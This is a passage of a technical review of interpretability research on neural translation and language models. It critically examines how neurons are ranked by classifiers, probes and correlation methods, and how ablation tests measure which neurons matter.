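The bottom neurons rank last because the classifier gave them weights close to zero. If we mask all the other neurons, each label's score barely changes from word to word, so the classifier gives nearly every word the same label. In the grid search, the lowest accuracy was 14.30%, with penalties so strong that they presumably reduced all the weights to zero. Keeping only the bottom neurons gave 15.8%, which is only slightly higher. For French, the bottom 10% scored exactly 23.8% in both the translation model and the language model, as we'd expect if both classifiers had defaulted to the same label. The low masking scores therefore follow almost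 automatically from how the method ranks neurons, and we can learn little from them about what the bottom neurons encode.

Masking also understates how much information the top neurons contain. The classifier learned their weights while 1,800 other neurons were also contributing to each label's score. Without those contributions, some labels' scores are too high and others too low, even if the top neurons contain enough information to tell the labels apart. Retraining adjusts the weights to the remaining neurons, which raises the English score from 69.8% to 89.1%.

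Surprisingly, a new classifier can label 80.6% of words correctly from the bottom 10% of neurons, the 200 that the original classifier used least. With the bottom 20%, accuracy rises to 87.2%, compared with 91.2% for the top 20%. A low-ranked neuron can therefore still have information about the property. Its rank may be low only because the original classifier already had the same information from other neurons.

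Dalvi and colleagues concluded that the information is distributed unevenly across the neurons, with more of it in the top-ranked ones. The test can't show what form the redundancy takes. Some bottom-ranked neurons may be near-copies of top-ranked ones that received low weights because of the L1 penalty. Or each may contain only a little information about the property, but 200 of them together contain enough for a good prediction. A classifier can also gain accuracy by recognising common words and remembering their usual tags, so some of the 80.6% accuracy may not reflect grammar.

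The morphological tags have the lowest masking scores for the top 10%, probably because a finer set of labels has to share the same 200 top-ranked neurons. After retraining, the gap between the top and bottom neurons for German morphology is only 3.9 points, so the ranking makes little difference there.

### Translation models and language models

After retraining, the gap between the top and bottom neurons was wider in the language models than in the translation models. For English parts of speech, the language models' top 10% of neurons scored 85.8% and their bottom 10% scored 62.4%. Averaged over part-of-speech and semantic tags, the top 10% beat the bottom 10% by 25.5 points in the language models and by 12.8 points in the translation models. Dalvi and colleagues speculated that translation models distribute information more widely, but added that the difference could be an artefact of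 the architecture, since only the translation encoders are bidirectional.

This caveat is serious because a one-directional network has half as many neurons as a bidirectional one with layers of the same size. If the language models had 500 neurons per layer like the encoders, 10% of their neurons would be 100 instead of 200. A smaller group would probably do worse whatever the network had learned.

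The result is also uneven, so it is weak evidence for a difference between the two tasks. Much of the language models' average gap comes from German parts of speech, where the bottom 10% of neurons scored only 41.7%, 45.5 points below the top 10%. For English semantic tags, the gap is larger for translation (12.2 points) than for language modelling (11.1). With 20% of the neurons instead of 10%, the average gaps shrink to 7.0 points for translation and 9.9 for language modelling.

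### The NeuroX toolkit

*NeuroX* (Dalvi, Nortonsmith and colleagues, 2019) describes the graphical toolkit in which the group released its code. The toolkit ranked neurons by cross-model correlation, linguistic correlation analysis, or simpler single-model measures such as variance. A user could pick a neuron from a ranked list, see which words activated it most, and view its activations across a sentence. The user could also set the neuron to zero or another value and see the effect on the translation and the overall score.

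The toolkit originally worked with only one translation library, but Dalvi, Sajjad and Durrani later redesigned it as a Python package for transformers (*NeuroX Library for Neuron Analysis of Deep NLP Models*, 2023). The new version has several methods for ranking neurons by a labelled property, including the elastic-net classifier, but cross-model correlation isn't on its list of methods. It can also label words by a rule, such as "ends in -ing", which helps when no annotated text exists.

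NeuroX's package page still lists support for OpenNMT-py, a translation library, as a planned feature. Development seems to have stopped. As of May 2025, Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, listed the last code change as October 2023.

### The same analysis in pretrained transformers

*Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to four larger models. ELMo is a recurrent network, and T-ELMo is its transformer version. BERT and XLNet are transformers of equal size, but BERT learned to fill in hidden words while XLNet learned to predict words in varying orders. A neuron here is one coordinate of a layer's output, not a unit inside a feed-forward layer. The three transformers lack the LSTM gates that make single coordinates special, so there is less reason to expect their individual coordinates to be meaningful.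 The classifier received all of a model's layers at once, a total of 9,984 neurons each for BERT and XLNet.

They also replaced the manual choice of λ₁ and λ₂, which they called "cumbersome and error-prone", with an automatic search for the highest value of:

```
S(λ₁, λ₂) = 0.5 (A_top − A_bottom) − 0.5 (A_none − A_all)
```

A_top is the accuracy with all but the top 20% of neurons masked, and A_bottom is the same for the bottom 20%. A_none is the accuracy without penalties and A_all is the accuracy with the penalties being tried, both using every neuron. Penalties that lower A_all by one point are therefore still preferred if they widen the gap between A_top and A_bottom by more than one point. For parts of speech in BERT, the search resulted in 0.001 for λ₁ and 0.01 for λ₂, far stronger penalties than the earlier 10⁻⁵.

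With these penalties, keeping only the top 20% of BERT's neurons and masking the rest left 90.16% accuracy on parts of speech, compared with 28.45% for a random 20% and 16.86% for the bottom 20%. The random group is a useful addition, since the earlier study compared only top with bottom. But the search chose these penalties because they separate top from bottom under masking, so we should expect a wide gap in this test.

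For a stricter test, Durrani and colleagues retrained the classifier on the top 1% of neurons, then the top 2% and so on, until accuracy came within half a point of the full classifier's. These are the results for BERT:

| Task | Number of labels | Neurons needed | Accuracy, all neurons | Accuracy, selected neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 44 | 400 | 96.04 | 95.86 |
| Semantic tags | 73 | 400 | 92.09 | 92.12 |
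| Chunking (marking where phrases begin and continue) | 22 | 1,000 | 95.01 | 94.99 |
| CCG supertagging (detailed syntactic roles) | 1,272 | 1,500 | 92.16 | 92.36 |

For part-of-speech tagging, 4% of the neurons were enough, while tasks that depend on sentence structure needed 10% to 15%. The number of labels alone doesn't explain this difference, because chunking has the fewest labels but needed more neurons than part-of-speech tagging.

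To check whether the classifiers had merely memorised words, Durrani and colleagues trained them on a control task in which each word has a random label. The drop in accuracy from the real task to the control task is called selectivity. For parts of speech in BERT, selectivity was 14.45 points with all neurons and 31.68 with the top 400. They took this as a sign that the selected neurons allow less memorisation. The same would probably be true of any 400 neurons, since a classifier with fewer inputs can memorise less, and they did not report selectivity for a random 400.

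In most of the models, the selected neurons for parts of speech and word meaning came mainly from lower layers and those for syntax from higher ones, which agrees with earlier work that trained a separate classifier on each layer. In BERT they were spread over all the layers. In XLNet, different labels tended to have different neurons, whereas the other models used the same neurons for several labels.

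Durrani and colleagues argued that a single classifier for all layers gives sharper results than a separate classifier for each layer. In T-ELMo, for example, earlier researchers had found nearly equal part-of-speech accuracy in layers 1, 2 and 3, but most of the neurons selected with the single classifier came from layer 1. The L1 penalty may partly explain this sharpness. If three layers contain near-copies of the same information, the penalty favours the slightly cleaner copy, and the other two layers appear to contribute little.

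### How much does the ranking add?

*Discovering Salient Neurons in deep NLP models* (Durrani, Dalvi and Sajjad, 2023), the journal version, dropped the ELMo models and added RoBERTa, a variant of BERT. It also retrained the classifier on random and bottom-ranked neurons. With 5% of BERT's neurons, part-of-speech accuracy was 95.92% for the top group, 94.12% for a random group and 93.20% for the bottom group, compared with 96.16% for all neurons. Across the three models and three tasks, accuracy with random neurons was never three or more points lower than with the top ones. For chunking in XLNet, accuracy was higher with the bottom neurons (92.35%) than with the random ones (91.63%).

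These figures show that although 4% of the neurons are enough, almost any 4% or 5% would come close, so the method doesn't locate the one place where a model stores parts of speech. In a multilingual version of BERT, the ranking made practically no difference for English. Accuracy was 94.60% with the top 5% of neurons, 94.55% with a random 5%, and 94.48% with either the bottom 5% or the whole network.

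The merging algorithm seems to matter under masking. Durrani and colleagues compared it with choosing the neurons with the largest weights. For parts of speech in BERT, the top 20% of neurons scored 90.16% with merging and 67.89% without it. On the semantic and chunking tasks, choosing by weight alone was usually no better than choosing at random.

Redundancy also depends on a model's later training. Durrani and colleagues fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on tasks such as judging the sentiment of a film review or deciding whether a sentence answers a question. In BERT, accuracy at predicting parts of speech from the bottom-ranked neurons stayed at about 93%. In XLNet, it fell from 91.20% to 35.22% after training on sentiment and to 10.39% after training on question answering, while accuracy from the top-ranked neurons stayed at around 95%. The top-ranked neurons in XLNet and RoBERTa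 also shifted towards lower layers, which Durrani and colleagues attributed to the higher layers specialising in the new task.

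## Can a classifier's ranking of neurons be trusted?

Linguistic correlation analysis takes its ranking from a classifier's weights, so the ranking means little if the classifier has learned little from the encoder. Dalvi and colleagues therefore compared the classifier's accuracy with a baseline that doesn't use the encoder at all. The baseline gives each word its most frequent tag and gives unknown words the most frequent tag overall. These are the accuracies in per cent:

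| Labels | Baseline | Translation encoder | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| French part of speech | 92.8 | 93.2 | 92.4 |
| French morphology | 89.5 | 88.0 | 90.1 |
| English part of speech | 91.6 | 93.5 | 92.9 |
| English semantic tags | 84.2 | 90.1 | 86.0 |
| German part of speech | 89.3 | 93.6 | 92.3 |
| German morphology | 83.7 | 87.3 | 86.5 |

The translation encoder's classifier beats the baseline by only 0.4 points for French parts of speech and is 1.5 points worse for French morphology. Dalvi and colleagues wrote that the classifiers beat the baseline in every case except French parts of speech in the language model, but they overlooked the morphology result. The gain is clearer for English semantic tags, where the translation encoder's classifier makes 37% fewer errors than the baseline, and for German parts of speech, where it makes 40% fewer.

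A classifier can score below the baseline even if the encoder holds grammatical information, because the baseline looks each word up directly, while the classifier has to recognise it from 2,000 activations. But to beat the baseline, a classifier needs information that a lookup table lacks, such as what the surrounding words are.

When retrained on only the top 20% of neurons, the translation encoder's classifier does less well against the lookup-table baseline, beating it only for German parts of speech and English semantic tags. For French morphology it reaches 80.6%, almost nine points below the baseline. The ranking may still put the most helpful neurons first, but those neurons may help the classifier mainly by identifying words.

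### Recognising words instead of grammar

*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example that a probe can learn that the vector for "walk" goes with the tag "verb" without learning anything about the word's role in a sentence. The probe would get "walk" wrong in "we went for a walk", but it would still score well because most words have one usual tag.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed control tasks as a test for this. They randomly assigned each distinct word one of 45 part-of-speech tags, kept that tag wherever the word occurred, and trained the probe to predict it. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so the probe can only succeed by identifying each word and memorising its tag.

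On the first layer of ELMo, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity (the gap between the two) of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units was about as accurate on real tags, at 97.3%, but it memorised far more, scoring 92.8% on random tags for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The linear probe was 0.6 points more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but 5.4 points less selective, so the first layer's advantage may come from making words easier to recognise.

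These results support Dalvi and colleagues' choice of a linear classifier, although even a linear probe learned most of the random tags. Their study predates control tasks.

The test also has problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are unlike real language because a word like "love" is always a noun or always a verb in them. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. It had the worst selectivity of the probes compared, although other tests in the same paper suggested that it was the best. The paper questions the assumption that accuracy on random tags comes entirely from the probe, since a representation that identifies words very clearly will also make random tags easier to learn. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability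 research, still presents selectivity as the way to put a probe's accuracy in context.

### What a large weight can mean

Even if a classifier has learned grammar, its weights can be a poor guide to which neurons matter. A neuron's contribution to a label's score is its weight times its activation. Suppose neuron P has a weight of 2 and its activations have a standard deviation of 0.5, while neuron Q has a weight of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. P typically moves the score by 2 × 0.5 = 1 and Q by 5 × 0.1 = 0.5. Linguistic correlation analysis ranks neurons by weight, so it places Q first even though P typically has twice the effect on the score.

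A strong penalty on large weights has the opposite effect. It favours neurons that vary a lot, because neurons that vary little need large weights to have any effect. Rescaling all neurons to the same standard deviation before training would remove both distortions, but Dalvi and colleagues don't mention doing so. Their penalties were weak, so the ranking probably still favoured neurons that vary little overall.

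A neuron can also have a large weight without containing any information about the label. Suppose neuron A equals the label plus some noise, and neuron B equals the noise alone. The best classifier subtracts B from A to remove the noise, which gives B a weight as large as A's. Ranking neurons by weight would therefore mislead someone looking for "the noun neuron".

### Choosing neurons by performance

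Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, suspected that classifier weights were too sensitive to things like scale, correlated neurons and penalties. They instead chose neurons by how well a probe performs using them. The obvious way to do this is to try every neuron alone, keep the best, then try each remaining neuron alongside it, and so on. Choosing 50 of BERT's 768 neurons this way would mean training more than 37,000 probes for a single grammatical attribute.

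They avoided this by using a probe that needs training only once. For each value v of an attribute, such as past or present tense, it estimates the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the activations h on words with that value. It assumes that these activations follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution N, and calculates the probability of each value by Bayes' rule:

```
P(v | h) = N(h | μ_v, Σ_v) P(v)  /  Σ N(h | μ_v', Σ_v') P(v')
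                                    v'
```

Testing a subset of neurons only requires deleting the other neurons' entries from μ and Σ. The search then adds the neuron that most improves predictions on held-out words.

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues applied this to 36 languages. On average, about 35 of the 768 neurons in the last layer of multilingual BERT held most of the information their probe could find about an attribute. For fastText, whose word vectors don't depend on context, about 10 were enough. They preferred mutual information (how much the activations reduce uncertainty about the attribute) to accuracy, which they had found misleading. On Latin, their probe was just over 65% accurate, but always guessing the most common value was about as accurate, and the mutual information was close to zero.

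The search has a different bias from the weights. If two neurons are copies, the second adds nothing once the first is on the list, so it ranks low even though it contains the same information. The probe also handles neurons badly when their activations aren't Gaussian. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues show a pair of fastText dimensions that their search did not favour, though the pair is informative about number in Portuguese. Their estimates also sometimes got worse as they added more neurons.

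In *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing*, Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022) avoided the Gaussian assumption by returning to a linear probe. During training, they repeatedly hid different groups of neurons, so that one set of weights had to work with many subsets. This avoids the problem that masking caused for Dalvi and colleagues' classifier. Across 29 combinations of language and attribute, the new probe generally extracted more information than the older linear probe or the Gaussian one.

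### Separating the probe from the ranking

All these studies used a probe both to rank neurons and to evaluate the ranking. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, argued that this confuses the quality of the probe with the quality of the ranking. Depending on the probe, the score can be high with badly chosen neurons or low with well-chosen ones. Belinkov had also co-written the study by Dalvi and colleagues, so the criticism came partly from within the original group.

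They tested two multilingual transformers, multilingual BERT and XLM-R, on nine languages, 13 grammatical attributes and three layers. Few languages have all the attributes, so this made 156 combinations per model. For each combination they compared a linear ranking, the Gaussian ranking and a new one called Probeless. The linear ranking used each neuron's average absolute weight across labels instead of the merging algorithm. Probeless needs no classifier. If q(v) is a neuron's average activation on words with value v, its score is the sum of the differences over all pairs of values:

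```
r = Σ |q(v) − q(v')|
   v,v'
```

If a neuron averages 0.5 on singular words and −0.1 on plural ones, the difference is 0.6. The noise neuron B from the earlier example would score close to zero, because its average is the same for every label.

Antverg and Belinkov also reversed each ranking and added a random one, which made seven rankings in all. They trained both the linear and the Gaussian probe on the top neurons from each ranking. In almost half of the combinations, the proper rankings did better than the random one and the random one did better than the reversed ones, as expected. In the rest, the choice of probe could matter more than the choice of neurons. Sometimes the Gaussian probe did better with random or even reversed rankings than the linear probe did with its own ranking. In other cases, the Gaussian probe modelled the activations so badly that the linear probe did better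 even with the wrong neurons.

The Gaussian probe was usually more accurate, especially with few neurons, but less selective. It won with poor rankings in some combinations, including most of the part-of-speech ones. Many of the words tagged for part of speech are function words such as pronouns and determiners, which are easy to memorise.

When the probe was kept the same, the order of the neurons affected how well it did. Significance tests across the combinations showed that both probes did better with proper rankings than with random ones, and better with random ones than with reversed ones. The linear probe did better with the Gaussian ranking when it had only a few neurons, and better with the linear ranking when it had more. The Probeless ranking usually did worse than both.

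### Encoded information and used information

A probe can find gender in a neuron even if no later part of the model uses that neuron for gender. To test whether the model uses the top-ranked neurons, Antverg and Belinkov changed them, ran the rest of the model and checked which word it predicted. They did this in English, Spanish and French. A change counted as a success if the predicted word kept its dictionary form but had a different value for the attribute, such as tense. "Makes" could become "made", for example, but not "prepared".

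In most cases, setting up to about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2 to zero, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, did not affect the predictions. When errors did appear, the new predictions were mostly common words or punctuation, and the rankings did not clearly differ.

Moving the neurons towards another value worked better. For a word with value v and a target value v', they changed each selected neuron j as follows:

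```
h_j  ←  h_j + α_j ( q_j(v') − q_j(v) )
```

The factor α_j was 8 for the top-ranked neuron and fell towards 0 further down the ranking. With the top 50 Probeless neurons for Spanish gender in layer 2, this gave the intended change in 37% of predictions, compared with 0% when they set the same neurons to zero. These are the results for the last layer of multilingual BERT, with the number of neurons changed in brackets:

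| Attribute | Linear | Gaussian | Probeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| English number | 11% (130) | 4% (60) | 17% (110) |
| English tense | 51% (60) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |
| Spanish number | 23% (150) | 16% (140) | 40% (80) |
| Spanish tense | 31% (130) | 18% (70) | 33% (60) |
| Spanish gender | 26% (130) | 16% (110) | 35% (60) |
| French number | 7% (110) | 11% (150) | 33% (120) |
| French tense | 14% (150) | 7% (110) | 15% (90) |
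| French gender | 14% (170) | 6% (140) | 20% (60) |

Over all three layers, Probeless beat the linear ranking in 19 of 24 cases. In XLM-R the two were much closer. Probeless won 11 cases, the linear ranking won 8, and 5 were ties. The Gaussian ranking did worst overall in both models, although it had done best with small sets of neurons in the probing tests. Antverg and Belinkov concluded that the information a model encodes overlaps with the information it uses but is not the same, and that Probeless tends to find neurons the model uses.

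The second conclusion is less secure, because the test favours Probeless. The intervention changes each neuron's value by a multiple of the difference between its averages, and Probeless ranks neurons by the size of that difference. For an attribute with two values, Probeless's top 50 neurons are therefore the 50 that the intervention changes most. A larger change to the vector tends to change more predictions, whether or not the model depends especially on those neurons. A fairer test would change the vector by the same total amount under every ranking.

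The difference between rankings also depended on the model. In a French-only model, changing 10 neurons in layer 2 or layer 7 altered grammatical number in 46% to 51% of predictions, whichever ranking the neurons came from.

Whichever ranking is better, a classifier may find information that the model encodes but doesn't use. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) lists this among the main concerns in the probing literature. In a translation encoder, for example, a classifier may find tense in neurons that the decoder ignores.

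### Do different methods choose the same neurons?

Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, looked for a way to compare rankings without relying on a classifier's accuracy. They first showed why accuracy was unsuitable. In BERT, a classifier trained on 100 random neurons was 92% accurate at detecting parts of speech, compared with 98% for one trained on the top 100 neurons from the best ranking. That ranking came from a linear classifier with only an L2 penalty, much like the classifier used for evaluation.

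They proposed measuring agreement instead, on the assumption that neurons chosen by several methods are more likely to be informative. The overlap between two lists is the number of neurons they share divided by the number that appear in either. If two lists of 50 share 33 neurons, for example, the overlap is 33/67, or 0.49. These are each method's average overlaps with the others for parts of speech in BERT:

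| Method | Basis of the ranking | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Probeless | Difference between average activations | 0.269 |
| Elastic net (linguistic correlation analysis) | Weights with L1 and L2 penalties | 0.258 |
| Lasso | Weights with an L1 penalty | 0.240 |
| Ridge | Weights with an L2 penalty | 0.177 |
| IoU | Match between high activations and the label | 0.156 |
| Gaussian | Greedy search | 0.086 |
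| Random | None | 0.021 |

Fan and colleagues report that the best methods share more than 60% of their top neurons, but only the closest pairs do. The elastic net shared up to 66% with Probeless and up to 64% with lasso, while ridge shared at most 29% with any other method. Ridge had the best classifier accuracy but only middling agreement, so which ranking looks best depends on the measure.

Agreement can also come from a shared bias. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that similar methods could form a "lobby" and outvote the others, and three of their six methods are the same classifier with different penalties. The match between Probeless and the elastic net is more impressive because Probeless doesn't train a classifier. But both may favour neurons with large activations. Probeless doesn't divide the difference in averages by the neuron's standard deviation. The elastic net here used penalties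 of 0.01, a thousand times stronger than in the original study, and these discourage the large weights that neurons with small activations need. Repeating the comparison with rescaled activations would show how much of the agreement remains.

### Which uses of the ranking survive?

Three of the four people who wrote this comparison had worked on the original study, so it is partly a defence of their own method. They accept that a classifier's accuracy is a poor test of a ranking, but they found that the elastic net chooses many of the same neurons as a method that needs no training. Antverg and Belinkov also found that the linear ranking was better than chance, even with another method's probe. Dalvi and colleagues had themselves cautioned that neurons ranked highly for a linguistic property may not be the most important ones for translation.

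The ranking is therefore a reasonable way to choose neurons to inspect by hand or change in an experiment. It can also support a claim that some neurons contain more information about a property than others, if the study rescales the activations, includes a random group of neurons for comparison and uses a control task. But it can't show that a property is stored only in the top-ranked neurons, since other groups of the same size often do almost as well. It also can't show that the decoder uses the top-ranked neurons. Showing that requires changing them inside the translation model and measuring the effect on the output.

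## Does translation quality depend on the neurons ranked highest?

Both groups of researchers tested whether a translation model uses its top-ranked neurons by setting neurons to zero and measuring how much worse the output became. They expected translation quality to fall more when they zeroed neurons from the top of a ranking than when they zeroed neurons from the bottom.

### How the erasure test works

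Bau and colleagues ran the encoder over a source sentence as usual, then set the chosen neurons to zero in the vector of every source word. They ran the decoder on the altered vectors and scored the translations with BLEU. They repeated this with more and more neurons, starting once from the top of the ranking and once from the bottom.

The test erases neurons only after the encoder has finished running, so they have already influenced the other neurons. Suppose neuron 17 counts words and neuron 40 uses that count to detect numbers at the start of a sentence. Erasing neuron 17 removes the count from the decoder's input, but neuron 40 keeps its value. The test therefore measures only the effect of the decoder losing the erased values. Dalvi and colleagues also ranked neurons in the encoder's first layer, which reach the decoder mainly through the second layer, so they presumably set neurons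 to zero while the encoder was running. In that case, the damage they measured includes any disruption inside the encoder.

An SVCCA direction combines many neurons, so there is no single coordinate to set to zero. Bau and colleagues removed directions by projection instead:

```
E' = E C (CᵀC)⁻¹ Cᵀ
```

E has one row per word, and the columns of C are the directions to keep. The formula replaces each word's vector with the closest vector that the kept directions can form. If every direction were a single neuron, this would set the removed neurons to zero.

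For example, in a layer of two neurons, removing the direction (1, 0) and keeping (0.6, 0.8) changes the word vector (1, 0) to (0.36, 0.48). Its weighted sum along the kept direction is still 0.6 × 0.36 + 0.8 × 0.48 = 0.6. Its first coordinate is still nonzero, but it is now always 0.6 times the kept sum, so it gives the decoder no additional information. The sums along different SVCCA directions are uncorrelated, so no linear formula can recover the removed sum from the kept ones.

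### The damage

These are the losses in BLEU points:

| Study | What was erased | From the top | From the bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bau and colleagues, English to Spanish | 50 of 500 neurons (MaxCorr, MinCorr or LinReg) | 15–20 | 2–3 |
| Bau and colleagues, English to Spanish | 5 SVCCA directions | 15 | – |
| Dalvi and colleagues, three language pairs | 50 of 2,000 neurons | 15–20 | 0.5 |

For comparison, Bahdanau and colleagues gained about nine points by adding attention to an English-to-French model. Bau and colleagues found the same pattern in their other language pairs, and also when they ranked neurons by comparing versions of a model saved during a single training run.

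Removing five SVCCA directions did about as much damage as erasing 50 neurons, and removing 50 directions left very poor translations. The comparison favours SVCCA because its list is less redundant and because removing one direction changes many neurons at once. Still, much of what the decoder needs seems to lie in a few directions that don't coincide with single neurons.

Erasing the bottom 50 neurons reduced translation quality less in the study by Dalvi and colleagues, as we'd expect, since their encoders have four times as many neurons. Dalvi and colleagues also tested their language models using perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next word. A perplexity of 50 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely words. Perplexity rose much more when they erased neurons from the top of the ranking than from the bottom.

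If the ranking were unrelated to importance, erasing neurons from the top or the bottom would reduce translation quality by similar amounts, so cross-model correlation is clearly related to something the decoder depends on. But neither study reports how much erasing random neurons reduces quality, so the top neurons may be unusually important, or most neurons may matter about equally and the bottom ones may matter unusually little.

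Erasing a large random group of units can do nearly as much damage as erasing a carefully chosen one. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) set units to zero in seven transformer language models and measured how often the models still preferred a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one. Erasing the 1% of units most responsive to a grammatical phenomenon lowered accuracy by 7.61 points on average, compared with 1.68 for a random 1%. With 5% of units, the losses were 15.17 and 12.72 points. This is relevant to the results of Bau and colleagues because they erased 10% of their neurons.

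### Would a simpler ranking do as well?

Cross-model correlation requires several trained models. To check whether one model would be enough, Dalvi and colleagues ranked a single model's neurons by variance and by distance from the mean. Each list shared less than 10% of its top 50 neurons with the cross-model ranking. In a German-to-English model, erasing neurons from either end of these lists reduced translation quality less than erasing them from the top of the cross-model ranking.

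This comparison matters because the main result might only reflect the size of the neurons' activations. Erasing a neuron, which means setting it to zero, changes little if its activations are already close to zero, so any ranking that happened to favour neurons with large activations would do well. The average squared change from erasing a neuron is its variance plus the square of its mean. A neuron that is always 0.8 has no variance and carries no information about any word, yet erasing it changes every word's vector by 0.8.

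The variance ranking covers the first part of that sum. Dalvi and colleagues don't define "distance from mean" precisely, so it's unclear whether their other ranking covers the second. Ranking neurons by their average squared activation would test the dull explanation directly. The results so far make that explanation less likely, at least for neurons that vary a lot.

Dalvi and colleagues also erased neurons from an English-to-French model in the order given by linguistic correlation analysis. The rankings for part of speech and semantic tags both did less damage than the cross-model ranking, which supports their warning that the neurons most useful for predicting a label may not be the most important for translation. The semantic tag ranking did slightly more damage than the part-of-speech ranking. Both did more damage than the cross-model ranking in reverse, but a random order might well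 have done so too, because the reversed list starts with the least damaging neurons they had found.

### Sharing or word position?

Several of the most widely shared neurons track a word's position in the sentence. Without this information, a decoder would struggle to attend to the right words in the right order. But these neurons may be widely shared simply because position is easy for any recurrent encoder to track. If removing them hurts translation mainly because position is lost, we can't conclude that shared neurons are important in general.

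In the English-to-Spanish model, erasing MinCorr's top 50 neurons did similar damage to erasing MaxCorr's, although 13 of MinCorr's top 20 track position, compared with 4 of MaxCorr's. This may be weak evidence against position as the explanation, because those four neurons are also in the top 20 for MinCorr and LinReg and could be responsible for much of the damage in all three cases. Erasing only those four, and then only the rest of the top 50, would show how much of the damage depends on position.

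### One neuron or fifty?

A loss of 15 to 20 points from removing 50 neurons averages 0.3 to 0.4 points per neuron, but it doesn't show that each one matters. A few neurons may cause almost the whole loss, or the loss may appear only when several are removed together. For example, if two neurons are copies of each other, the decoder might work with either one but fail when both are removed.

Vision researchers were having a related argument at the time. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether units that respond mainly to one class of image are especially important. (This is a separate study from the criticism of SVCCA by Morcos, Raghu and Bengio.) They measured a unit's class selectivity as:

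```
selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)
```

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average on all the others. A unit that averages 0.9 on dogs and 0.1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.8. They then set single units to zero and recorded how much the network's loss changed. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and the change in loss was only 0.095. In a network trained on small colour photographs it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less, mostly in the early layers.

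Morcos and colleagues also found that networks that generalise well depend less on individual units. Of 200 networks with the same design and training data, the five that performed best on new images were less affected by the removal of units than the five that performed worst. The researchers warned that studying highly selective units may be misleading, though they hadn't tested units selective for features such as wheels or fur.

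In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) agreed that removing one unit barely changes overall accuracy, but they also measured accuracy on each class. In a network trained to recognise 365 kinds of place, removing a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% on youth hostels and 15% on bedrooms. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50%. For more than half of the units in that network's last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy by over 10% on at least one class.

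The largest of 365 drops in accuracy will look large partly by chance, so Zhou and colleagues repeated the test after randomly rotating the layer, removing arbitrary directions instead of units. The largest drops were smaller, which showed that the units were more specialised than those directions. They also removed units in groups, each time choosing the one that most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing five units reduced accuracy by about 28% on average, and removing ten reduced it by more than 40%, while removing random units made almost no difference.

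Their result doesn't conflict with the finding that selectivity predicts overall damage poorly, because overall accuracy averages over many classes that a specialised unit doesn't affect. BLEU can hide damage in the same way. Erasing a neuron that matters only inside parentheses could spoil every parenthesis in the test set but lower the score by a fraction of a point. The bottom-ranked neurons may therefore be essential for rare constructions, even though erasing 50 of them lowers BLEU so little. Measuring errors separately for verbs, plurals or parentheses would reveal such cases.

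Bau and colleagues ranked neurons by agreement between models, not by selectivity, so the result of Morcos and colleagues doesn't contradict theirs. But that result does mean that finding a neuron with a clear meaning is no evidence that translation depends on it. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) adds that redundancy across units may make single-unit results hard to interpret, and that removing units from a trained network can't show whether the network needed to learn them. For example, a translation encoder trained without position neurons might find another way to represent word order.

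### Is zero a neutral value?

Both groups of translation researchers erased individual neurons only by setting them to zero. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for a model's components. If a neuron's value is normally between 0.5 and 0.9, setting it to zero gives the decoder a value that never occurred in training, and the translation may get worse for that reason alone. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) raises this objection to zeroing parts of networks trained without some form of layer dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

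Setting a neuron to zero can cause problems even when zero is a normal value for it. Dalvi and colleagues show a position neuron that is strongly negative at the start of a sentence, near zero in the middle and strongly positive at the end. Fixing this neuron at zero signals to the decoder that every word is in the middle of the sentence.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call these two kinds of damage deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes information that the model needs. Spoofing inserts false or contradictory information. To reduce spoofing, they replace a component A with whichever constant harms the model least:

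```
a* = argmin  E[ L( M_A(X, a), M(X) ) ]
        a
```

M(X) is the model's normal output on input X, M_A(X, a) is its output with the component fixed at a, and L measures the difference between them. The best constant contains no information about the input, so if another replacement that ignores the input does more damage, the extra damage must come from spoofing.

They tried this on GPT-2 small, an early transformer language model, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which should continue with "John". For the median component, replacing its value with the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as replacing it with zero, 33.0% as much as using its mean, and 17.7% as much as resampling, which uses its value from another random input. These components were attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks, so the ratios may not hold for LSTM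 neurons. But they show that most of the damage from setting a component to zero can be spoofing.

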